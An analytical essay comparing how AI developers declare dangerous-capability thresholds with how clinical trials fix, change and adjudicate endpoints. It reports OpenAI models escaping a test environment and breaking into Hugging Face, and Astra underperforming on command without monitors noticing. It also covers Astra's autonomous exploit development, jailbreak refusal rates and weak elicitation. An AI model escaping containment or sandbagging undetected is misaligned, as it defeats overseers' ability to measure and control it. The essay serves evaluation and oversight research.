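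Before testing a model, a developer could fix a cutoff score for each test and a rule for combining the results. It can hide the scores from reviewers, though not which model they are judging. If someone later suspects that a test is faulty, reviewers who haven't seen the model's score could decide whether to discard the test. A positive result would count unless reviewers found a fault in the test or a closer investigation, using a standard also fixed in advance, showed that the alarm was false. Because no list of tests will cover every danger, the developer could still declare on other evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, even if every score is below its cutoff.

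## Crossings declared in 2025 and 2026

When a developer announces that a model may be dangerous, it usually gives one of three verdicts. "Crossed" means the developer believes the model has the ability described in the threshold. "Cannot rule out" means the developer lacks the evidence to say the model falls short. "Treated as crossed" means the developer has applied the safeguards, whether or not it believes the model has the ability.

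Only "crossed" means that the model has the ability. A developer may be unable to rule out an ability because the model is close to having it or because the tests are poor, and the chance that the model has it could be 5% or 60%. "Treated as crossed" describes what the developer did, and acting on a small chance is often sensible. If a missing safeguard does 20 times as much harm as an unneeded one, a developer should apply the safeguard whenever the chance of a crossing is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If developers treat a threshold as crossed for ten models that each have a 10% chance of having the ability, a reader who counts ten crossings will be wrong about nine of them on average.

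Doctors make the same distinction. They may start treating a suspected heart attack before the troponin result arrives, but in a trial the event counts as a heart attack only if the evidence meets the trial's definition.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra, which OpenAI was still developing, was not involved. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this only the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments, and it published no scores. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher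 than High.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later.

### The evidence

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. The model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. This was the most striking result but also one of the least informative. A perfect score means that the test is saturated and can't distinguish Astra from a more capable model. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI adds that the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that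 it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two unreported flaws.

The new test largely solves the problem of recall, but 20 items give only a rough score. If a model succeeds on 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. All 20 flaws are in V8, whereas the threshold requires exploits in many systems. The two unreported flaws are better evidence than the score, because the threshold is about finding unknown flaws.

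To test that ability directly, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

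Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

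The table compares this evidence with each part of the condition about exploits.

| Requirement | Evidence that Astra meets it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | OpenAI and Irregular both saw them | Very little |
| Every level of severity | The browser and operating system attacks were both severe | OpenAI gives no separate finding on severity |
| Many hardened, critical systems | Two hardened systems in OpenAI's expert tests, and other real products in Irregular's | Two is not many, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets |
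| No human help | Experts only supervised | They had to point Astra to the right version of the browser |

Irregular's failures don't disprove OpenAI's successes, because the two may have meant different things by "hardened" and OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. The evidence is weakest on the threshold's requirement of "many" systems. OpenAI also tried Astra on 22 pieces of software resembling those in its own systems, and Astra broke into ten, nearly all through previously unknown flaws. Those successes make the ability look general, but OpenAI does not say that the ten were hardened or critical.

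OpenAI was probably right to apply the Critical label, given how much damage could follow from wrongly withholding it. But it had to read "many" generously, and it relied on judgement more than it did in biology. For each biology test, the system card gives a score that would suggest a crossing, but it gives no such scores for the cybersecurity tests.

### Which condition Astra met

OpenAI did not say, even in the system card, which condition it based the label on, but its explanation closely follows the condition about exploits. The expert tests also bear on that condition, because OpenAI designed them to show whether Astra could develop zero-day exploits by itself.

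Irregular's tests of long, multi-stage attacks provide the closest evidence on the other condition, devising and carrying out new attack strategies. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, 32 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results show that Astra can carry out a long attack, but not that it can invent a new kind of attack or succeed against a hardened target.

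The most reasonable reading is that Astra met the exploit condition and that its ability to devise new attacks is undetermined. OpenAI could have said this in one sentence without helping attackers.

### What OpenAI paused

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's actual response was more selective, and much of it concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

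| Date in 2026 | What happened to development |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | It announced a pause on internal Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned run and a significant number of other tasks stayed on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra |
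| 1 September | It announced that Astra was Critical, with some small experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | It released Astra |

OpenAI therefore slowed Astra's development but never fully halted it. The two-week pause was mainly a response to the breach, since OpenAI used the time to secure its training systems. Work on Astra that met the new rules continued, and in August OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems.

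OpenAI could argue that the rule never required a halt, because the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and by the time OpenAI said that Astra had, it also believed that its safeguards were sufficient. The choice of verdict then matters a great deal, because "cannot rule out" led to extra safeguards but not to a halt, although Astra may have been just as dangerous in early August as in September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". The framework does require extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, but it doesn't specify whether an unresolved doubt should trigger the halt. Such a doubt should trigger it, at least until further tests settle the matter, because a company could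 otherwise avoid the rule by taking a long time to reach a conclusion.

### Whether OpenAI revised the framework first

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it appears not to have done so. Its September announcement links to the April 2025 version, and the system card uses the same two conditions. On 18 August, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, according to Axios. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards.

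The 2025 version describes the High standard for safeguards but leaves the Critical standard for later, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI partly filled this gap on 1 September by explaining that the safeguards had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. It concluded in the same announcement that its safeguards were good enough, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with. A trial would have the same problem if its investigators published the margin for success together with the result.

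OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report, and OpenAI published a summary of it.

OpenAI restricted the release. When asked to write a demonstration attack for a software flaw, Astra completed the task in 2.4% of tests with its normal safeguards and in 92% with the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. Most users can therefore get very little of the ability that earned Astra its Critical label. Astra's refusals alone don't guarantee this, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters and monitoring. When testers used tricks designed to get past the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

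### Astra's other verdicts

The same system card contains a less certain verdict on biology and chemistry. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with an indicative score based on how well experts do. Astra's training makes it refuse some questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
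|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virus experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the third test only because of the adjustment. The test has 60 questions, and the adjustment turned 16 refusals into correct answers. Astra would have needed to get ten of those 16 right to reach 80%. Counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution, since someone might find a way around them, but it makes the adjusted score an upper estimate. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated.

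OpenAI concluded that it should, as a precaution, treat Astra as High, and that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. But in the summary at the start of the same chapter, it wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level. A reader who stops at the summary will think OpenAI has established an ability it only suspects.

OpenAI also decided that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology. Astra scored below the indicative level on all four tests of biological design. It came closest on a test about engineered viral shells, where it scored 0.53 and the indicative level was 0.60. OpenAI set these levels with advice from outside experts but calls them preliminary. A more serious problem is that all four tests concern design, so they provide little evidence about the other Critical condition, which covers making even a known threat without human help.

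OpenAI judged Astra to be below High on AI self-improvement. In one test, Astra solved 32 of 41 problems from OpenAI's research, mostly bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI says this was below the indicative level, but the card's account of the test doesn't give that level.

These negative verdicts depend on Astra having done its best. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this unprompted in the capability tests, but the result makes low scores less reassuring. The cybersecurity verdict doesn't have this weakness, because it rests on a working attack on a browser, which a model can't fake.

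### Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic first acted on a doubtful case in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in its announcement that it could no longer clearly rule out a crossing, as it could for every earlier model, but had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold.

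Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. A better plan is only a surrogate for a weapon, and the trial with 153 novices later found that good results on paper may not carry over to the laboratory. Anthropic responded with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters for weapons questions. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day under the older, weaker standard.

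Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. Publishing both the uncertainty and the decision was more informative than publishing either alone.

In February 2026, Anthropic made the opposite decision about Claude Opus 4.6, concluding that it could not replace an entry-level researcher. Most of the automated tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that better tools could make the model a replacement within three months. The survey is useful because the employees knew both the job and the model, but the evidence is limited. If the 16 were a random sample, a result of zero would still be compatible with as many as 17% of such employees believing that it could. Employees may also be less sceptical of their own company's model than outsiders.

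Anthropic nevertheless published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, which it associated with the next level of safeguards. The company had promised such reports for future models because it expected them to be close to the threshold. A developer can therefore apply some of the safeguards tied to a threshold even when it concludes that a model hasn't crossed it.

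OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets" for Astra. Anthropic was still using a precautionary verdict for biology in September 2026, 16 months after Opus 4, when its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as reaching the lower threshold, for known weapons. By then, Anthropic's quick biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low. This long uncertainty is acceptable if the safeguards stay in place, but readers still don't know how much the models help.

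In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. Also in November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the company's overall progress rather than on one model.

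Anthropic's verdicts have not led to a pause like OpenAI's. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A reader can't infer from a verdict alone whether a company will carry on, slow down or stop.

### An alert at Google DeepMind

In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The model could help at some stages of making a weapon but did not consistently get people past the most difficult ones. Google DeepMind released it with precautionary safeguards and planned further assessment. An alert is a weaker warning than "cannot rule out", because a developer can issue one while believing that the model is still below the critical level.

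The table compares the main decisions. In each case, the developer itself decided whether its model had crossed the threshold.

| Model and date | Verdict | Condition concerned | Main evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Cannot rule out; treated as crossed | Helping people with basic training make weapons | Trial of written weapons plans | ASL-3 security and filters |
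| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Useful help at some stages | Precautionary safeguards and more assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Not crossed | Replacing an entry-level researcher | Survey of 16 employees | Sabotage risk report published anyway |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Cannot rule out | Either cybersecurity condition | Early test results and expert assessments | Some work paused, stronger security and monitoring |
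| Astra, 1 September 2026 | Crossed | Not stated, but probably zero-day exploits | Attacks on a browser and an operating system | Release two days later with restricted access |
| Astra, 3 September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | Three of four written tests | High safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Quick tests could no longer show low risk | Safeguards for known weapons |
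| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Not crossed | Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Biology tests | Safeguards for new weapons not triggered |

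## Changing definitions and tests to suit the result

In each of these decisions, the developer had also written the threshold and chosen the tests, and could change either. Clinical trial investigators have similar freedom over their endpoints. Other researchers have measured how often investigators change endpoints without saying so, and trialists have developed several defences against this.

### Steering a composite

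An investigator who wants a positive result can add to a composite endpoint a frequent, minor event that the treatment almost certainly prevents. This breaks no rule if the protocol includes the event before the trial begins. When Ferreira-González and colleagues removed the milder events from 27 statistically significant composites, only seven stayed significant.

Events that depend on a doctor's decision can make a useless treatment look good if doctors know who is receiving it. For example, a trial might have 1,000 patients in each arm and test a drug that does nothing. In each arm, 20 patients die and another 200 come to hospital with chest pain. Doctors admit 60% of the chest-pain patients in the control arm, but they worry less about those on the new drug and admit only 45%. Death or admission then occurs in 140 control patients and 110 treated patients, a statistically significant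 reduction of 21%.

Investigators can also change the endpoint after some results have come in. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, which looks at early results so it can stop a harmful treatment. Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues (2008), in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, reviewed 1,772 trials from eight journals. They found 28 trials, with 79,396 participants in total, in which early results had led to changes that could have biased the trial. Most of the changes were to the trial's size, but four trials changed their endpoints.

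One of the four compared the drugs fludarabine and chlorambucil for chronic leukaemia. Its main outcome was complete remission until an early analysis showed that significantly fewer patients were responding to chlorambucil. The investigators then switched to progression-free survival, the time until a patient dies or their disease worsens, and gave the early result as their reason. Tharmanathan and colleagues compare this kind of change to moving a bet onto the winning horse during the race.

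### CAPRICORN

CAPRICORN is a more complicated case because the change worked against the drug. The trial tested carvedilol, a beta-blocker, in 1,959 people whose hearts were pumping weakly after a recent heart attack. Its main endpoint was death from any cause, tested at the usual 5% level.

Partway through, the monitoring committee noted that fewer patients were dying than expected, which left the trial too small. The steering committee, which ran the trial, added a second main endpoint: death or hospital admission for cardiovascular problems. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, it assigned 4.5% to the composite and 0.5% to deaths. Deaths alone would now count as a success only if the p-value was below 0.005. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect.)

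| Endpoint | Carvedilol | Placebo | Hazard ratio | p-value | Required p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiovascular admission | 340 (35%) | 367 (37%) | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Death | 116 (12%) | 151 (15%) | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

The trial missed both targets, but it would have succeeded under the original plan. To reach a p-value of 0.005, it would have needed about 12 fewer deaths among patients taking carvedilol.

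The composite failed because carvedilol did not reduce admissions enough. Subtracting the deaths from each total leaves 224 patients on carvedilol and 216 on placebo who were admitted to hospital and survived. Coats (2001), in *CAPRICORN*, attributes this result to a large number of admissions for non-specific chest pain. Adding a frequent event to a composite is therefore risky, even when investigators hope it will help.

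Tharmanathan and colleagues suggest that the new composite was an attempt to get a positive result. It is at least as likely that the steering committee made the change without knowing that carvedilol was preventing deaths. The committee reportedly acted on the overall death rate, and it would hardly have made the standard for deaths ten times as strict if it had known. The reporting is harder to defend than the decision. The main paper, *Effect of carvedilol on outcome after myocardial infarction* (2001), explained the change, but its abstract gives the p-value of 0.03 for deaths without mentioning the threshold it had to meet.

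It is reasonable to call the trial a failure even though fewer patients died, because if the investigators could claim success on either the composite at 4.5% or deaths at the old 5%, a useless drug would have up to a 9.5% chance of passing. Coats expected regulators to refuse carvedilol for these patients, but the FDA approved it after its advisers had considered other carvedilol trials and experience with similar drugs, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim*. The newsletter gives the required p-value as 0.004, which the result also missed. Using wider evidence was better than relaxing the standard for one trial afterwards.

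### COMPare

Many investigators change an outcome without disclosing it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared the reported outcomes with those specified before each trial began.

The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, about five per trial, without saying that these were new. Authors declared only 14% of the outcomes they added. Of the trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy that needed correcting.

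The 87% includes trials that left out a single secondary outcome or reported one at a different time, so it does not mean that almost every trial misled its readers about the treatment. More worryingly, 13 trials did not report at least one of their main outcomes anywhere. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research, which found that switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials where anyone had checked.

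The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although their reports included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could make the comparison themselves, which had taken the team one to seven hours per trial.

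A planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one, as editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* pointed out when they wrote that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". COMPare allowed for this by counting a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors disclosed the change. The team also disclosed that it had added two outcomes to its own study after writing the protocol.

### How trialists guard against it

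Trialists register a trial by entering its outcomes in a dated public database before it starts. Readers can then detect a later switch, but only if they compare the reported outcomes with the registered ones. They also need a single plan to compare against, and the COMPare project found one trial with three different sets of outcomes across two registers and a protocol.

A locked analysis plan covers the choices that a registry entry leaves open, such as which statistical test to use and how to handle data from patients who drop out. The investigators finish it before they see results for each trial arm, so they can't try several methods and keep the one that gives the most favorable result.

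The FDA advises that people who have not seen a trial's early results should propose any changes to it, except changes that concern safety. *Comparison of telemonitoring combined with intensive patient support with standard care* describes a heart trial that recruited slowly. The investigators extended recruitment and changed their statistical tests. The trial's monitoring and ethics committees approved the changes, and the investigators published the amended plan.

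Working blind prevents people from choosing an endpoint because of the trial's results, but they can still choose one because of what they already knew, such as, in DAPA-MI, the drug's effect on weight.

Two sets of guidelines, both revised in 2025, cover trial protocols and finished reports. Under SPIRIT, investigators should state in the protocol where readers can find the analysis plan and how they will communicate important amendments. Under CONSORT, authors should disclose in the report any important changes made after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give reasons. Reporting rules do little unless someone enforces them. The older version of CONSORT already required authors to disclose changed outcomes, and all five journals in COMPare were listed as supporters, but the *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply.

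### Anthropic's revision of October 2024

Anthropic first made major changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy after a year of using it. It published a review alongside the new version, listing four ways it had fallen short of the old one.

| What Anthropic found | What it changed |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
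| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold safety buffer | Dropped the figure |
| Testers had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy | Removed an ambiguity about whether this required a policy change |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | Began tracking such gaps |

Anthropic argues that the three-month schedule made its teams test often when they should have been testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This is plausible, but a three-day delay would justify an extension of only a few days. The case for another three months depends on whether the slower tests are better.

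Under the buffer, a model that passed the tests was supposed to stay below the threshold even if its effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) grew sixfold. Anthropic planned to test again after a fourfold increase, which left some margin for error. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how models would improve, because testers could not yet predict the right buffer with confidence. If that is right, the sixfold figure overstated the protection, and dropping it was honest. But outsiders can't check an informal estimate the way they could check a number.

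The same revision downgraded a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Under the old policy, a model with this ability needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. The new policy made the ability a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards but does not require them. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold before it understood the threat well, and now believed this level of ability did not require ASL-3.

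Anthropic also tightened its policy in places, for example by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI development. This makes it harder to dismiss the whole revision as a convenient loosening.

A smaller change in May 2025 is more troubling, because Anthropic lowered a security standard just before it had to meet it. The standard, for ASL-3, already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a foreign state. On 14 May, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, and later that month it applied the standard for the first time. In publishing the change, Anthropic argued that the danger from known weapons depends on many people having access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. But an employee who stole the weights could post them online, which would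 also give many people access.

### Moving the alarm after it rings

Google DeepMind's option to raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it can be useful. Suppose a company sets an alert at 50% on a test and believes danger begins at about 90%. A model scores 55%, and experts who examine it find it can do little of practical use. Raising the alert to 65% could be sensible, because an alert that every new model triggers soon loses its value.

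The company makes this decision when it most wants to hear that the model is safe. If the next model scores 68% and the company raises the alert to 75%, each step may look reasonable even though the buffer has shrunk from 40 points to 15. Under Google DeepMind's framework, changes are meant to keep the buffer appropriate, but the framework does not set a minimum.

The framework also does not require Google DeepMind to announce such a change. Its alert thresholds are not in the published document, so one could change without appearing in the public list of revisions. Publishing the old and new thresholds, with the reason for each change, would let outsiders see whether the alerts ever become more sensitive.

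### Dropping a category

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would address the problem through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

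In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. The old Critical level covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their interests. Society may need its own defences against such a model, but Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should still prepare for it.

The criteria are sensible, and the gradual harms of ordinary propaganda plausibly fail the one about immediate or irreversible damage. But a model that met the old Critical level could presumably persuade people to do something immediate and irreversible. OpenAI published the criteria at the same time as the decision it used them to justify, so nobody could see how it would have applied them to a category it wanted to keep. Google DeepMind kept a manipulation level but labelled it exploratory. Similarly, OpenAI could have put persuasion on its list of research categories, which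 is for risks that do not yet meet the criteria.

### When a rival goes first

Some frameworks let a developer weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to remain more protective than the other company. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one.

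Google DeepMind considers other companies' models when it judges whether a release is acceptable. If similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards, its own release adds less risk.

Anthropic's clause has widened over time, according to GovAI. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's own modest safeguards are the default, and it will go beyond them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

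The reasoning behind these clauses is partly sound, because strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from another. But a promise to stay slightly more protective than the weakest company provides little protection. Suppose one developer's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. If the first developer relaxes its filters to 85%, it is still more protective than the rival, but 15 times as many dangerous requests get through its filters. OpenAI's promise to check the effect on overall risk could prevent this, if OpenAI applied the check strictly.

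GovAI points out that such a clause also gives a company a reason to argue that its model adds little risk when it adds a lot. To guard against this, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

### Weak elicitation

A developer can also get a reassuring result without rewriting anything, by making little effort to find out what its model can do. In 2024, some of Anthropic's tests left out two basic techniques: asking the model to reason step by step, and giving it several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic said it disclosed the gaps in an internal report and thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

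The number of attempts allowed per task can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A model that solves each task on 20% of attempts will score about 20% with one attempt per task, but about 89% with ten independent attempts if a single success counts. A developer with a cutoff of 50% could therefore place the model above or below it by choosing the number of attempts, a detail that few readers would notice. A model may also underperform without the developer causing it, which could likewise put its score below the cutoff.

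Anthropic's old policy included a figure for elicitation, 1% of compute. In the 2024 revision, Anthropic dropped the figure and aimed instead to match the effort it expected from attackers. This is a better goal, because a fixed budget can be too small to match a determined attacker, but it is harder to verify. A developer could match attackers' effort in a way others can check by setting the number of attempts, the tools and the hours of expert work before each round of tests, then publishing them with the scores. If testers find a better technique halfway through, they should use it and report the results with and without it.

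### Telling learning from convenience

Developers need to revise their thresholds because some of the early ones were guesses. To help distinguish a company that has learned something from one that wants a different result, readers can ask when it made the change, who knew the results at the time, whether the company published the change, and whether it raised or lowered the threshold.

Asking who knew the results is less useful for AI than for trials, because developers test their models throughout development and the people who rewrite a threshold usually know roughly how recent models have performed. A company could come closer to a blind amendment by revising its thresholds before it tests a new model, or by asking outside experts who have not seen the scores to propose the wording.

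The other questions still separate the cases fairly well.

| Change | Timing | Effect | Published | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's autonomy threshold became a checkpoint | After a year of testing | Looser | Yes, with a reason | Probably learning |
| Anthropic doubled its testing interval | After a missed deadline | Looser | Yes, with the lapse | Some of each |
| Anthropic excluded more insiders | Just before the standard applied | Looser | Yes, with a reason | Looks convenient |
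| OpenAI dropped persuasion | After testing several models under the old rules | Looser | Yes, with new criteria | Some of each |
| Google DeepMind raises an alert threshold | After a model reaches it | Looser | Not required | Impossible to tell from outside |

A company whose revisions all loosen its rules deserves suspicion, even though a looser rule is not always worse. Anthropic's revisions have gone in both directions. In 2026 it made its threshold for new biological weapons easier to cross by lowering the amount of harm required, but in July of that year it added a condition to its research threshold. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to list the changes, which helps readers check whether its rules are getting looser.

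A company that has good reasons to change a threshold can remove most of the doubt about the change by judging its current model under both versions. The EXCEL investigators could have avoided much of their dispute this way. OpenAI will soon have a similar opportunity, because it already had early evidence about Astra when it began rewriting its framework in August 2026. If the new version changes the definition of Critical, OpenAI should say which level Astra would reach under each version.

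## How trials adjudicate events, and whether it changes the result

Even when a definition stays the same, someone has to apply it, whether to an AI model or to a patient. PURSUIT, a trial of the anticlotting drug eptifibatide, enrolled 10,948 people with heart attacks or unstable chest pain at 726 hospitals in 27 countries. Its main endpoint was death or a new heart attack within 30 days. Doctors at every hospital had the same written definition of a heart attack, but an endpoint adjudication committee decided which events met it. Such a committee is a central group of doctors who judge possible events in patients they have not treated. American and European regulators recommend these committees, which take a great deal of work, but there is surprisingly little evidence that they change results.

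### The committee at work

The committee starts by agreeing on written rules, usually called a charter. CUPID is a trial of treatments for calcified heart arteries. Its protocol, *Assessment of Cutting-Balloon Angioplasty with Novel Bioabsorbable Polymer-Coated Everolimus-Eluting Stent*, requires the rules to cover the minimum information the committee needs and the steps for classifying an event. In *CHARITY*, a heart failure trial, adjudicators first practise on test cases to make sure they apply the definitions the same way.

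Next, someone has to find the possible events. The simplest method is to wait for hospitals to report them, but PURSUIT's organisers searched for them. Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues describe the search in *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial*. A computer program checked every patient's data for warning signs, such as a raised blood marker, a suspicious heart tracing or an urgent procedure to restore blood flow. It flagged 5,005 patients, 46% of everyone in the trial. The search was deliberately broad, and the committee later decided that 72% of these patients had not had a new heart attack. *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes* reports that researchers in a group of diabetes trials also searched the trial databases for events that hospitals had not reported.

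Staff then compile a file on each patient, with blood results, heart tracings and discharge summaries, translated where necessary. Adjudicators must not learn which treatment the patient received. This takes extra care in a trial like ATTACK, where patients and their doctors know who is taking aspirin. The trial's protocol, *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, requires staff to redact the records before the adjudicators see them.

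In PURSUIT, two doctors reviewed each file separately, and their decision was final if they agreed. If they disagreed, a panel of senior cardiologists decided by consensus without knowing what the first two had concluded. If each reviewer misjudges 10% of files and their errors are independent, both will misjudge only 1%, and the 18% on which they disagree will go to the panel. In practice the gain is smaller, because an unclear heart tracing is likely to mislead both reviewers.

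As a quality check, the panel also reviewed 10% of the files on which the first two doctors had agreed and found no systematic inconsistencies. The result shows that the committee applied its rules consistently, but not that the rules were good.

Other trials have lighter procedures. In ATTACK, the two reviewers discuss each case and the committee's chair settles any disagreement. CHARITY requires only one adjudicator per event, who receives the local doctor's interpretation and states in writing whether it is right. Using one adjudicator is cheaper, but someone who starts with the local doctor's interpretation may be too ready to accept it.

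According to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, the committee's decision usually replaces the local doctor's in the analysis, although some trials combine the two.

An adjudication committee judges one patient at a time, deciding, for example, whether that patient had a heart attack. Its members should not know how either arm is doing. A separate data monitoring committee compares the arms during the trial but does not decide whether a particular patient had an event.

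Adjudicators are independent of the doctors who treat the patients, but not necessarily of the trial's funders. PURSUIT's committee belonged to the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which also coordinated the trial in North America. Two drug companies, COR Therapeutics and Schering-Plough, funded the study. Blinding is therefore the main protection against bias from adjudicators who want the drug to succeed.

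### When the committee and the hospitals disagree

PURSUIT's committee counted 1,415 patients with new heart attacks, while the hospitals counted 766. The two disagreed on 983 patients. They agreed on 91% of all patients in the trial, but mostly because so many plainly had no new heart attack. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.50.

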